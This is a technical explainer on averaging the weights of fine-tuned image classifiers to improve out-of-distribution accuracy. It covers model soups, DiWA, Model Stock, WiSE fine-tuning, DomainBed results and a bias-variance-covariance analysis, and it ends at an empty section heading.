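# Averaging fine-tuned models from different starting points for out-of-distribution generalisation

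## Fine-tuning, distribution shift and averaging weights

Weight averaging combines several neural networks into one by taking the mean of their parameters. The networks must share an architecture, so that every parameter in one has a counterpart in the others. In the work described here, they are copies of a single pre-trained network that have each been fine-tuned, or trained further, on a task. The technique attracts interest largely because the averaged network often classifies images unlike those in its training set more accurately than the individual networks do. It also takes no more computation to run than one of them.

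The models being averaged can all start from the same pre-trained weights or from different ones. In *Model Ratatouille*, Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) proposed starting the fine-tuning runs from copies of the pre-trained model already trained on various other tasks, and averaging the weights only after the runs finish.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x, here an image, into a prediction. θ is the set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce error. Pre-training does this on a large general dataset such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and continues training on the dataset for the target task, which is usually much smaller.

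An image classification network has two parts. The featuriser, which is nearly the whole network, turns the image into a list of numbers called features. The classifier, which is the last layer, turns the features into a label. Pre-training produces a good featuriser, but the pre-trained classifier is of little use for tasks whose categories differ from ImageNet's. The standard approach is therefore to download the featuriser, attach a new classifier with one output per category, and fine-tune the whole network on the target task. Practitioners usually do this several times with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update) and keep the run that scores best on held-out validation data.

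P_id is the distribution that produced the training data, and P_ood is some other distribution. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of new examples from P_id that the model labels correctly, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the same share for examples from P_ood. For a model trained on scans from one hospital, new scans from that hospital are an ID test. Scans from another hospital, with different scanners and patients, are an OOD test, and accuracy on them can be much lower.

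### How a random classifier spoils good features

The new classifier commonly starts from random weights, which can harm OOD accuracy when the whole network is then fine-tuned. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the featuriser and trains only the classifier (the linear probe). Averaged over ten distribution shifts, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing ID (85% against 83%) but less accurate OOD (59% against 66%).

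Their explanation rests on a simplified model in which both parts are linear. A matrix B turns the input into features, a vector v weights the features, and the prediction is vᵀBx. If the rows of X are the training inputs and Y holds the correct answers, the squared error is ‖XBᵀv − Y‖², and its gradient with respect to B is

2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

The factor X at the right-hand end of the gradient causes the problem. If the training inputs do not extend in a direction u, then Xu = 0. The gradient multiplied by u is then also zero, so Bu, the features for that direction, never changes. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only along the directions that the training data span. As the classifier adapts to the changed features, it comes to fit the unchanged ones badly. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

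A small example shows the effect. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, and pre-training has learned the single feature that matters, B = (1, 1). In every training example, x₂ is zero. Linear probing learns the head v = 1 and gives the right answer everywhere. Fine-tuning from v = 0, in very small steps, increases v and the first entry of B together until their product reaches 1, at about v = 0.79 and B = (1.27, 1). The network then computes x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is right on the training examples but wrong whenever x₂ is not zero. Stopping sooner would not help, since v is even smaller earlier in training. Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for their more general model.

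If v had started at 1, there would have been no error to correct and B would not have changed. The remedy is therefore to train a linear probe first, then fine-tune the whole network from there. In the experiments, this order changed the features ten to a hundred times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. The diagnosis applies when the pre-trained features are good and the shift is large. With poorer features, or with test data very close to the training data, fine-tuning can beat linear probing OOD as well. The linear probe is also useful for weight averaging because it gives many separate runs the same sensible classifier to start from.

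### Two kinds of distribution shift

"Out-of-distribution" covers changes of quite different sorts. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, separated two of them.

Diversity shift is a change in which inputs occur, while the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, a model trained to recognise pedestrians in photographs taken on summer days may then have to recognise them in snow. The new pictures look unlike any in the training set, but what counts as a pedestrian has not changed.

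Correlation shift is a change in the relation between input and label. Suppose that nearly every fork in the training photographs lies on a white tablecloth and nearly every spoon on bare wood. A model can score well by using only the table to predict the label. If the pairing is reversed in the test photographs, this shortcut gives the wrong answer almost every time, even though both kinds of table appeared in training.

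The formal definitions concern features that do not determine the label, such as background, colour or style. Let p and q be the probabilities in training and in testing, and let z be a value of such a feature. Ye and colleagues put z in a set S if it occurs in only one of the two environments, and in a set T if it occurs in both. Then

diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

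Both quantities lie between 0 and 1, and the square root keeps rare features from contributing much. To estimate them on real images, Ye and colleagues train a network to distinguish training examples from test examples, then use the features it learns.

*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser version that has become common in the averaging literature, in which diversity shift means that p(x) differs between training and test, and correlation shift means that p(y|x) differs. The two versions differ when a background merely becomes rarer at test time, which changes p(x) but adds nothing to the first integral above. They agree when, for example, the test set consists of sketches and the training set has none.

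### Averaging weights and averaging predictions

Suppose that M fine-tuning runs have produced weights θ₁, …, θ_M. Ensembling, the older way to combine them, averages what the networks predict:

f_ENS(x) = (1/M) · [f(x; θ₁) + … + f(x; θ_M)].

Weight averaging moves the mean inside the function:

f_WA(x) = f(x; (θ₁ + … + θ_M)/M).

At test time, an ensemble has to store all M networks and run each new image through every one of them, so twenty members need twenty forward passes. Weight averaging produces a single network of the ordinary size, which needs one pass however many runs were averaged. Training takes the same compute either way, since both methods need all M runs.

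If f were linear in θ, the two formulas would give identical predictions. Neural networks are far from linear, and there is no general reason to expect the midpoint between two good sets of weights to be good. For example, a network can compute x exactly using two hidden units that each pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise (ReLUs, the standard choice). The first unit receives x, the second receives −x, and the output is the first minus the second. Swapping the two units, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged but turns every weight of 1 into −1 and every −1 into 1. Averaging the original and swapped networks therefore makes every weight zero, so the output is zero for all inputs, whereas an ensemble of the two networks would still return x.

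Real networks have a great many such rearrangements, and nothing makes two networks trained from unrelated random weights end up with matching ones, so the success of weight averaging came as a surprise. Averaging seems to work for fine-tuned models because they start from the same pre-trained network. This tends to leave them in a region where models along the straight line between two sets of weights stay accurate, a property called linear mode connectivity. Researchers have observed this in particular models and training settings, and it can fail.

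### The DomainBed benchmark

Most of the image experiments on these methods use DomainBed, a software testbed. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced it because researchers had been testing rival methods on different data, with different networks and different ways of choosing hyperparameters. DomainBed's first release contained seven datasets, each divided into several domains that share a set of classes. Two of the datasets consist of artificially altered handwritten digits, and the averaging papers take their main scores from the other five, which use real images.

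| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | four photograph collections: Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 | 10,729 | 5 |
| OfficeHome | art, clipart, product images, real photos | 15,588 | 65 |
| TerraIncognita | wild animals at four camera-trap locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photos, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

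Ye and colleagues found that diversity shift dominates in PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, and Ramé and colleagues describe all five datasets that way. Good scores on these datasets are therefore evidence about diversity shift. To study correlation shift, researchers often use Colored MNIST, where the correlation between a digit's colour and its label in some domains is reversed in another.

The test is to hold out one domain, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the held-out domain. For PACS this could mean training on art, cartoons and photos and testing on sketches. Each domain is held out in turn, and a dataset's score is the mean accuracy over its domains. For each held-out domain, the protocol uses 20 fine-tuning runs with randomly drawn hyperparameters. It also splits each domain's images at random, with 80% for training or final testing and 20% for validation, and repeats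 the whole procedure on three different splits. With 22 domains in all, one method needs 1,320 runs.

Choosing among the 20 runs is difficult because in a real application there would be no labelled examples from the unseen domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz examined three selection rules. The first pools the validation images of the training domains and picks the run with the highest accuracy on them. The second holds out each training domain in turn and picks the hyperparameters that carry over best. The third uses validation images from the test domain itself, which they call an oracle and do not accept as a valid way to benchmark. The main experiments on averaging follow the first rule, so every choice, including which runs to average, relies only on ID validation data. The runs that perform best on this data may not perform best OOD.

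In the ratatouille experiments, Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, pre-trained on ImageNet. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, the standard number in DomainBed, except on DomainNet, where it lasted 15,000. The earlier experiments on diverse weight averaging used the same set-up. Both sets of experiments also depart from the original DomainBed protocol by drawing hyperparameters from a narrower range. The learning rate is 1, 3 or 5 × 10⁻⁵, where DomainBed allows anything from 10⁻⁵ to about 3 × 10⁻⁴, and the batch size (the number of images per step and domain) is fixed at 32. The restriction is reasonable, because runs with extreme settings may end up too far apart to average, but the resulting scores are not strictly comparable with those obtained under the wider range.

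A researcher therefore ends up with 20 fine-tuned networks for each held-out domain and each split, and usually keeps one and deletes the other 19. With averaging, all 20 can contribute to the final model, so there is less reason to produce them all in the same way. The researcher then has to decide which runs to make and at what point to average them.

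## Averaging runs that share one starting point

A single training run can supply several sets of weights to average with almost no extra compute. Gradient descent passes through thousands of them, and a researcher can save some as checkpoints and take their mean. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces this idea to work on stochastic optimisation by Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990. However, checkpoints from one run resemble each other closely. Separate runs produce more varied weights but take more compute, and much of the research since has been about how many runs an average needs.

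### Averaging along one run

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, adapted the idea to deep networks and called it stochastic weight averaging (SWA). They first train a network in the usual way, for all or perhaps three-quarters of its normal training time. They then continue with a learning rate that either stays high or falls and jumps back up in cycles. They save the weights w once per epoch (one pass through the training data) or at the bottom of each cycle. If the mean already covers n sets of weights, a new one enters by

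w_SWA ← (n · w_SWA + w) / (n + 1).

This needs only one extra copy of the network in memory. The mean does not affect training, which continues from w. The high learning rate keeps the weights changing, so the checkpoints differ. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using statistics gathered during training, need one more pass over the data at the end to gather those statistics for the averaged weights.

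Izmailov and colleagues plotted the loss on planes through the saved checkpoints and found that the checkpoints lay near the edge of a broad region of low loss, with their mean closer to the middle. The surfaces of training loss and test error had similar shapes but did not line up exactly, so a point in the middle was more likely to have low test error than one at the edge. The mean often had a slightly higher training loss than the solution from ordinary training, but a lower test error. On ImageNet, ten epochs of SWA raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 0.8 percentage points. These results are all for ID test sets.

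Two later methods carried single-run averaging over to unseen domains. Both take the mean of the weights from training step a to training step b:

θ_avg = (θ_a + θ_{a+1} + … + θ_b) / (b − a + 1).

*SWAD* (Cha et al., 2021) uses validation results to choose a and b, the steps where averaging starts and ends, to try to leave out the part of the run where the network overfits. This adds three hyperparameters, which need tuning for each dataset. *Ensemble of Averages* (Arpit et al., 2021) avoids this tuning by averaging from step 100 to the end of the run. Both methods raised accuracy on unseen domains. With the simpler average, ranking models by ID validation accuracy also came closer to ranking them by OOD accuracy, which makes it easier to choose among runs on DomainBed.

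Single-run averaging can still lose much of what pre-training provided. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on the sketches in DomainNet and tested it on real photos, paintings and clipart. CLIP is a network that OpenAI pre-trained to match images with their captions. A moving average along the run improved accuracy on sketches but did substantially worse OOD than methods that train only a small part of the network. None of the existing methods they compared did better OOD than CLIP did before fine-tuning.

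### Interpolating back to the pre-trained weights

CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning, a method called zero-shot classification. It computes features for one phrase per category, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the phrase whose features best match those of the image. A large zero-shot CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet and averaged 73.3% on five shifted versions of it. Training a new last layer on ImageNet raised the ImageNet score to 85.4% but lowered the average on the shifted versions to 71.8%.

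Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, set out to get the ImageNet gain without the loss elsewhere. Their method, WiSE fine-tuning, averages the zero-shot weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁.

The formula gives the zero-shot model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the averaged model makes exactly the same predictions as an ensemble of the two. When fine-tuning changed the whole network, the models in between still worked in these experiments, and many were more accurate than both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models.

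The five shifted test sets recur in nearly all the later work on this kind of averaging:

- ImageNet-V2 repeats the collection of the original test set.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches.
- ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes.
- ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies.

On these sets, WiSE fine-tuning improved accuracy by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and it also raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. On six other shifts, including satellite images from new places and small changes between video frames, setting α = 0.5 improved accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning. It never lowered accuracy on the original distribution by more than 0.3 points.

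Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift, because it was close to the best value across their experiments. Whether 0.5 is a good choice depends on the fine-tuning method. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that middle values of α were not near the best for a model fine-tuned on partly masked images. This may be because such training moves the weights out of the low-loss region around the pre-trained model.

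### Model soups

WiSE fine-tuning uses one run. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) proposed averaging the models from the many runs of a hyperparameter search.

1. Take one pre-trained network θ₀, with a classifier that every run will share. For CLIP this can be the caption-based classifier or a linear probe.
2. Draw M hyperparameter configurations. They can differ in learning rate, weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), training time, data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and the random seed, which determines the order of the data.
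3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of θ₀ under each configuration. The runs are independent and end at θ₁, …, θ_M.
4. Choose a set S of runs and average their weights: θ_S = (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} θ_i.

Uniform selection puts every run into S. Greedy selection goes through the runs one at a time:

```
sort the runs by validation accuracy, best first
S = {first run}
for each remaining run i, in order:
    if accuracy(mean of S and i) >= accuracy(mean of S):
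        add i to S
return the mean of S
```

Suppose four runs, A to D, have validation accuracies of 80.0%, 79.6%, 79.1% and 76.0%. The set starts with A alone. The mean of A and B scores 80.7%, so B is added. The mean of A, B and C scores 80.5%, so C is permanently excluded. The mean of A, B and D still scores 80.7%, so D is added. The final network is (A + B + D)/3. It includes D, the weakest run, because the rule depends only on how adding a run changes the average's accuracy.

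The rule keeps a run whenever adding it does not lower validation accuracy, so a tie is enough. (*Model Ratatouille* states the condition the other way round, evidently by mistake.) Because the best run goes in first, the result can never score below it on the validation data, but this guarantee does not extend to OOD data.

In their main experiment, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP network, ViT-B/32, on ImageNet 72 times with random hyperparameters. They set aside about 2% of the training images for greedy selection, which kept five runs.

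| CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet (%) | Mean of five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |
| Best run on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best run | 79.89 | 43.87 |

The two best runs differ by half a point on ImageNet but by four points on the shifted sets, so picking the best run from a hyperparameter search leaves OOD accuracy largely to chance. Both soups are more accurate than either run on the shifted sets. The uniform soup is the most accurate there, but it falls slightly below the best single run on ImageNet because it includes the poor runs. The greedy soup, which selects runs using only ImageNet images, is one point more accurate than the uniform soup on ImageNet and 0.7 points less accurate on the shifted sets. The ensembles are the most accurate on ImageNet,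 but not on the shifted sets.

The same approach worked on larger models. For ALIGN, another network pre-trained on images and text, greedy selection kept five of 12 runs, and their average beat the best single run by 0.5 points on ImageNet. For ViT-G/14, a much bigger vision network, it kept 14 of 58 runs. Their average scored 90.94% on ImageNet and 85.02% on the shifted sets, against 90.72% and 84.38% for the run with the best validation accuracy. Each of the 14 models was already a moving average along its own run, so the two kinds of averaging can be combined.

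Wortsman and colleagues also learned the coefficients by gradient descent on the validation images, instead of setting them equal. With a separate set of coefficients for each layer, the averaged model reached 81.37% accuracy on ImageNet and 50.87% under distribution shift, only slightly better than the greedy soup. Learning the coefficients also requires holding all the models in memory at once, which is a serious obstacle for large networks.

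Soups have weaknesses that ensembles lack. Runs with a high learning rate can end so far from the others that models with weights in between are less accurate, and including these runs in a uniform soup lowers its accuracy. Averaging weights also does little for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, whereas ensembling improves it. The gains from soups on ImageNet were also smaller for a network pre-trained on ImageNet-22k, a larger labelled dataset, than for CLIP or ALIGN.

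Wortsman and colleagues also measured the angle between the updates θ₁ − θ₀ and θ₂ − θ₀ for pairs of runs, and compared the averaged network's accuracy with the mean accuracy of the two runs. Pairs with wider angles gained more from averaging, and changing the learning rate, the augmentation or the seed could widen the angle. This suggests making the runs differ on purpose, as long as they do not end up too far apart.

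### Diverse weight averaging

Ramé and colleagues designed diverse weight averaging (DiWA) for unseen domains, reasoning that models with different errors average better. The algorithm is nearly the same as for model soups. They applied it to DomainBed.

1. Give the pre-trained ResNet-50 a classifier, either random or from a linear probe, and start every run from these same weights.
2. Draw 20 configurations from the narrow DomainBed ranges. They vary the learning rate, weight decay and dropout (the share of units that training switches off at random). The order of the data, the random augmentations and the number of training steps differ too.
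3. Fine-tune under each configuration and keep the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy from each run.
4. Average all 20 checkpoints, or choose among them by greedy selection, which Ramé and colleagues call restricted selection.

A larger version averages the 60 runs from all three random splits of the data. This average has to be uniform, because an image held out for validation in one split may be a training image in another.

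To test whether separate runs are worth the extra compute, Ramé and colleagues compared 60 checkpoints from one good run with 60 checkpoints from 60 different runs. They trained on three domains of OfficeHome and tested on the fourth, art. They ranked each set by validation accuracy, started with the top checkpoint, and added the others to the average in order until it included all 60. The two sets started level and both improved as checkpoints were added, but the average from different runs gradually became more accurate than the average from one run. Checkpoints from different runs also made errors on different images more often than checkpoints from the same run.

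Averaging lost its advantage, and could do worse than the individual models, when the runs used hyperparameters from extreme ranges or started from different classifiers. Sharing the pre-trained featuriser is therefore not enough to make weights safe to average.

### Model Stock

DiWA gets its runs from the usual DomainBed hyperparameter search, but someone who would otherwise fine-tune only once would need much more compute to use it. In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) tried to get most of the benefit with two runs, using a regularity in how fine-tuned weights are arranged.

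Fifty fine-tuning runs of CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet differed only in their random seed. In any given layer, all the updates had almost the same length, and the angle between any two was almost the same. The runs therefore lay on a thin shell around a common centre, and averaging their weights moved the result towards that centre. Average accuracy on the shifted test sets was 46.4% for a single run, 47.8% for the averaged weights of two runs, 48.5% for five and 48.9% for all 50. Adding the second run gave more than half of the total gain.

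The method estimates where the centre is without making the other 48 runs. For one layer, let w₁ and w₂ be the updates from the pre-trained weights, with common length l and angle φ between them. Let w̄ be their mean and μ the centre, that is, the mean update over very many runs. By symmetry, the nearest point to μ in the plane of the two updates lies on the line from the pre-trained weights through w̄. Projecting μ onto this line shows how far along it to go:

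t = (w̄ · μ) / (w̄ · w̄) = l² cos φ / [½ l² (1 + cos φ)] = 2 cos φ / (1 + cos φ).

The merged layer is then θ₀ + t · w̄. If the two updates point in the same direction, t is 1 and the merged layer is the plain average of the two fine-tuned layers. At 60 degrees t is ⅔, and at 90 degrees it is 0, which restores the pre-trained layer. With N runs the formula becomes t = N cos φ / (1 + (N − 1) cos φ), which approaches 1 as N grows. In effect, this is WiSE fine-tuning with the average as the fine-tuned model and a separate α computed for each layer from the angle. Jang and colleagues usually apply it at the end of every epoch, although it can also merge two finished runs.

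The Model Stock paper compares its method, which uses two fine-tuned runs, with soups in two training set-ups. With light augmentation, Model Stock scored 79.9% on ImageNet and 51.0% on the shifted sets. The greedy soup, chosen from 48 runs, scored 80.4% and 50.8%, and the uniform soup 79.8% and 52.1%. With longer training and stronger augmentation, Model Stock reached 81.2% on ImageNet, just above the greedy soup, but only 48.7% under shift, two points below that set-up's greedy soup and nearly three below its uniform soup. Two runs can therefore replace dozens on ImageNet, but whether they can under shift depends on the training set-up, and the uniform soup scored higher under shift in both set-ups.

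Jang and colleagues attribute the gains to closeness to the centre, but their measurements fit this explanation better on ImageNet than under shift. Applying the formula once to two finished runs gave 50.4% accuracy on the shifted sets. With four runs, the merged weights were closer to the centre, but accuracy fell to 49.8%. The mean of all 50 runs, their stand-in for the centre, had even lower accuracy. The formula also pulls the merged weights towards the pre-trained weights, and this pull weakens as runs are added, which matches the fall in accuracy. The pull probably accounts for much of the OOD gain, as it does in WiSE fine-tuning.

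They also question whether varied hyperparameters matter. Averaging two members of a greedy soup improved ImageNet accuracy, but when they first averaged 20 seeds for each of the two configurations, averaging the two resulting models brought no further gain. This test covered only ImageNet. Under distribution shift, the uniform soup of varied runs scored 51.5%, compared with 48.9% for the mean of 50 seeds. Some of that difference may come from unusually robust runs in the soup.

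### Editing a single run

In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) first tested how much Model Stock depends on the runs it merges. They took 70 of the CLIP checkpoints from the original soups experiment, which vary in hyperparameters as well as seed, and merged every pair. Many merged models were worse than the better of their two parents, both on ImageNet and under distribution shift. The merged models that improved on both came from pairs whose updates pointed in similar directions.

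This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that wider angles help, because the two comparisons are different. Wortsman and colleagues compared the plain average of two runs with the runs' mean accuracy, which is easier to beat than the accuracy of the better run. Model Stock also shrinks the update when the angle is wide, so merging a poorly aligned pair loses much of what the runs learned in fine-tuning.

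The paper's own method, MonoSoup, needs one fine-tuned checkpoint and no data. It edits each layer's update, W = W_fine-tuned − W₀, in three steps.

1. Apply singular value decomposition, which writes W as a sum of simple patterns, each with a singular value σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … that gives its size.
2. Split the sum after the k largest patterns into W_high and W_low. The cut-off k comes from the effective rank, a measure of how many patterns carry the update. It is small when a few patterns dominate and large when the sizes are similar.
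3. Put the parts back with new coefficients: W₀ + λ_high W_high + λ_low W_low.

The coefficients are

λ_low = ρ + (1 − ρ) c and λ_high = 1 − λ_low.

Here ρ is (σ_{k+1}/σ₁)², and c is the size of W_low divided by the size of W. If σ_{k+1} is a fifth of σ₁ and W_low is half the size of W, then ρ = 0.04 and c = 0.5, so λ_low = 0.52 and λ_high = 0.48. If both coefficients were exactly 0.5, the edit would be the same as WiSE fine-tuning at α = 0.5. MonoSoup therefore also moves the model back towards the pre-trained weights, but it sets the distance separately for the strong and weak parts of each layer. Deleting the weak part altogether lowered both ID and OOD accuracy on ImageNet.

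MonoSoup raised mean accuracy on the shifted sets for all 70 checkpoints. Applied to the checkpoint with the best OOD accuracy, it raised the mean from 50.7% to 50.9%, and a version with a hand-set cut-off reached 51.6%. The greedy soup scored 50.7% and the uniform soup 51.4%. However, finding that checkpoint requires labelled images from the shifted sets. Someone with only ImageNet data would pick the checkpoint with the best ImageNet accuracy, where MonoSoup reached 48.9%, or 50.0% with the hand-set cut-off. The results therefore do not fully support the paper's title. One run can recover part of the benefit, but choosing the right run requires labels that a soup does not need.

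Aminbeidokhti and colleagues also use one run, but they change how the model is trained. Their method, GMixout, trains a random subset of the weights for a number of steps while the rest stay at reference values. It then moves the reference towards the trained weights and draws another subset. The update is Φ_new = λΦ_old + (1 − λ)Δ, where Φ is the reference, Δ the trained weights and λ a fixed number below 1. They treat the successive subsets as members of an implicit ensemble. They report better results than model soups across five vision benchmarks, with less training compute. Unlike MonoSoup, GMixout cannot repair an existing checkpoint.

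### Searching with validation images

*Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (Buades and Lisani, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a trial-and-error search. The search starts from the pre-trained weights θ₀, two fine-tuned checkpoints and a set of labelled validation images.

1. Add the mean of the two checkpoints as a third candidate.
2. For each candidate θ, test θ + λ(θ₀ − θ) with eight values of λ from −0.8 to 0.8. Positive values move it towards the pre-trained weights and negative values move it away. Replace the candidate whenever validation accuracy rises.
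3. Add the mean of the three resulting candidates as a fourth, and repeat the test for all four with steps of at most 0.04.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest validation accuracy.

This makes 56 trial moves, each needing a pass over the validation images but no training. They ran it on CLIP ViT-B/32 and tested on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, so their three-set averages are not comparable with the five-set averages above. When they used a shifted dataset to guide the search, they validated on 20% of its images and tested on the rest.

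| Method | Images guiding the search | ImageNet (%) | Mean of three shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained CLIP | none | 63.3 | 47.2 |
| Better fine-tuned checkpoint | none | 78.4 | 41.9 |
| Mean of the two checkpoints | none | 79.0 | 43.6 |
| Model Stock | none | 79.7 | 48.9 |
| Search | ImageNet | 79.5 | 47.5 |
| Search | ImageNet-A | 76.4 | 51.8 |
| Search | ImageNet-R | 71.3 | 51.4 |
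| Search | ImageNet-Sketch | 77.2 | 51.9 |

The search did worse than Model Stock on both measures when it used only ImageNet images. When it used images from a shifted set, it did two to three points better under shift, and the benefit carried over to the shifted sets not used in the search. However, ImageNet accuracy fell by between 2.5 and 8.4 points.

The improvement therefore seems to come from the labelled shifted images. Buades and Lisani do not report a comparison with WiSE fine-tuning with α tuned on those same images, which would have been natural because the search includes it as a special case. For someone who has such images, two runs may well be enough. DomainBed does not allow such images, and there the argument for many runs still depends on how averaging affects the errors of individual models.

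## Why averaging reduces error under distribution shift

The leading explanation is that weight averaging works like ensembling but takes less compute. Fine-tuning runs that agree on familiar images often disagree on unfamiliar ones, and averaging their predictions cancels some of what is peculiar to each run. In the DiWA paper, Ramé and colleagues turned this idea into a formula for the expected error. The formula implies that averaging should help with some distribution shifts and not with others, which experiments can test.

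### Why weight averages resemble ensembles

Let θ_WA be the mean of M sets of weights and let Δ_m = θ_m − θ_WA be the distance and direction from that mean to run m. If Δ_m is small, a Taylor expansion approximates the prediction of run m by that of the averaged network plus a linear correction:

f(x; θ_m) = f(x; θ_WA) + ∇f(x; θ_WA)ᵀ Δ_m + O(‖Δ_m‖²).

Here ∇f is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights, and the last term is a remainder that grows with the squared distance. Now average both sides over the M runs. Differences from a mean always add up to zero, so the linear corrections cancel and leave

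f_ENS(x) = f_WA(x) + O(Δ²),

where Δ is the largest distance between any run and the mean.

A network with two weights, f(x) = abx, illustrates the remainder. Suppose one run ends at a = b = 1.1 and another at a = b = 0.9. The averaged weights are both 1, so the averaged network computes x, while the ensemble computes (1.21x + 0.81x)/2 = 1.01x. If the runs had ended at a = b = 2 and a = b = 0 instead, the averaged network would still compute x, but the ensemble would compute 2x. The distance between the runs is ten times larger in the second case, and the gap between the two outputs is a hundred times larger, x instead of 0.01x.

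The argument therefore covers only weights that lie close together. It doesn't apply to cases like the swapped ReLU units described earlier, where the two networks are far apart. To see whether it applies to real fine-tuned networks, Ramé and colleagues compared weight averages with ensembles of two to nine models on OfficeHome, again with art as the test domain. The weight averages scored about the same as the ensembles, and usually slightly higher.

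### Splitting the expected error

Because the two methods nearly agree, a known result about ensembles carries over to weight averages. Imagine repeating the whole training procedure many times, with new training data and a new configuration each time. Let f̄(x) be the mean prediction over all these repetitions, and let y be the correct answer. Then:

- bias(x, y) = y − f̄(x) is the error that would remain after averaging every possible run.
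- var(x) is the expected squared difference between one run's prediction and f̄(x).
- cov(x) is the expected product of two runs' differences from f̄(x). It is high when runs in the same average tend to err in the same direction.

The expected squared error of the averaged network is

E[error] = E[bias² + (1/M) · var + ((M − 1)/M) · cov] + O(Δ̄²).

The expectation on the right is over test examples, and Δ̄² is the expected square of the largest distance from the mean. Ramé and colleagues call the last part the locality term. The fractions come from the variance of a mean. M predictions have M variances and M(M − 1) covariances between them, and taking the mean divides their sum by M².

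In a made-up example where bias² is 0.10, var is 0.08 and cov is 0.03, ignoring the locality term, a single model has an expected error of 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18. Averaging five models reduces this to 0.14, and averaging 20 reduces it to 0.10 + 0.004 + 0.0285 = 0.1325, but no number of models can bring it below 0.13. Lowering cov to 0.02 reduces the error of the 20-model average to 0.123, a bigger improvement than any number of extra runs could give. Ramé and colleagues found similar diminishing returns from adding runs on OfficeHome, where about ten seemed to be enough.

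The derivation assumes noise-free labels and squared error, whereas the benchmarks measure classification accuracy. It also assumes that the runs are identically distributed, meaning that the same random process generates each one. DiWA's runs meet this condition because their configurations are drawn at random. Successive checkpoints of one run differ in distribution because later ones have had more training, but numbering them in random order makes them identically distributed without changing their mean.

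Covariance can never exceed variance, so, apart from the locality term, averaging cannot make the expected error worse than that of a typical member. The average can still be worse than the best member, so greedy selection can be worthwhile. The guarantee also fails if the weights are too far apart, and training the runs more differently lowers the covariance but tends to increase the distance between them. DiWA requires only that models on the lines between the weights stay accurate, not that the weights be close enough for the locality term to be negligible, so the formula is a guide to the method rather than a strict guarantee of its results.

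### Correlation shift and bias

Averaging leaves the bias term unchanged, so the formula predicts little benefit when bias causes most of the error. Let f_S(x) be the correct answer for input x in the training distribution and f_T(x) the correct answer in the test distribution. Ramé and colleagues assume that the networks, taken together, fit the training distribution almost perfectly, so f̄ is close to f_S there. The expected squared bias on test data is then approximately

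∫_seen (f_T(x) − f_S(x))² p_T(x) dx + ∫_unseen (f_T(x) − f̄(x))² p_T(x) dx.

"Seen" covers inputs that can occur in training, "unseen" covers those that cannot, and p_T is the test distribution.

The integral over seen inputs measures correlation shift. If a cue is paired with one label in training and the opposite label in testing, every well-trained network predicts the label the cue had in training, and so does their mean, however many networks are averaged.

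Diversity shift can increase bias as well as variance, because the bias term includes an integral over unseen inputs and diversity shift produces such inputs, for example sketches when the training set has none. Averaging does not reduce this added bias. Pre-training may help if the featuriser gives a sketch of a dog and a photograph of a dog similar features, since the sketch is then less unfamiliar to the rest of the network.

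The assumption of a near-perfect fit is reasonable for large networks trained with sensible settings on plenty of data. It is less reasonable for *Ensemble of Averages*, which starts averaging at step 100, before the network has had time to fit the training set.

### Diversity shift and variance

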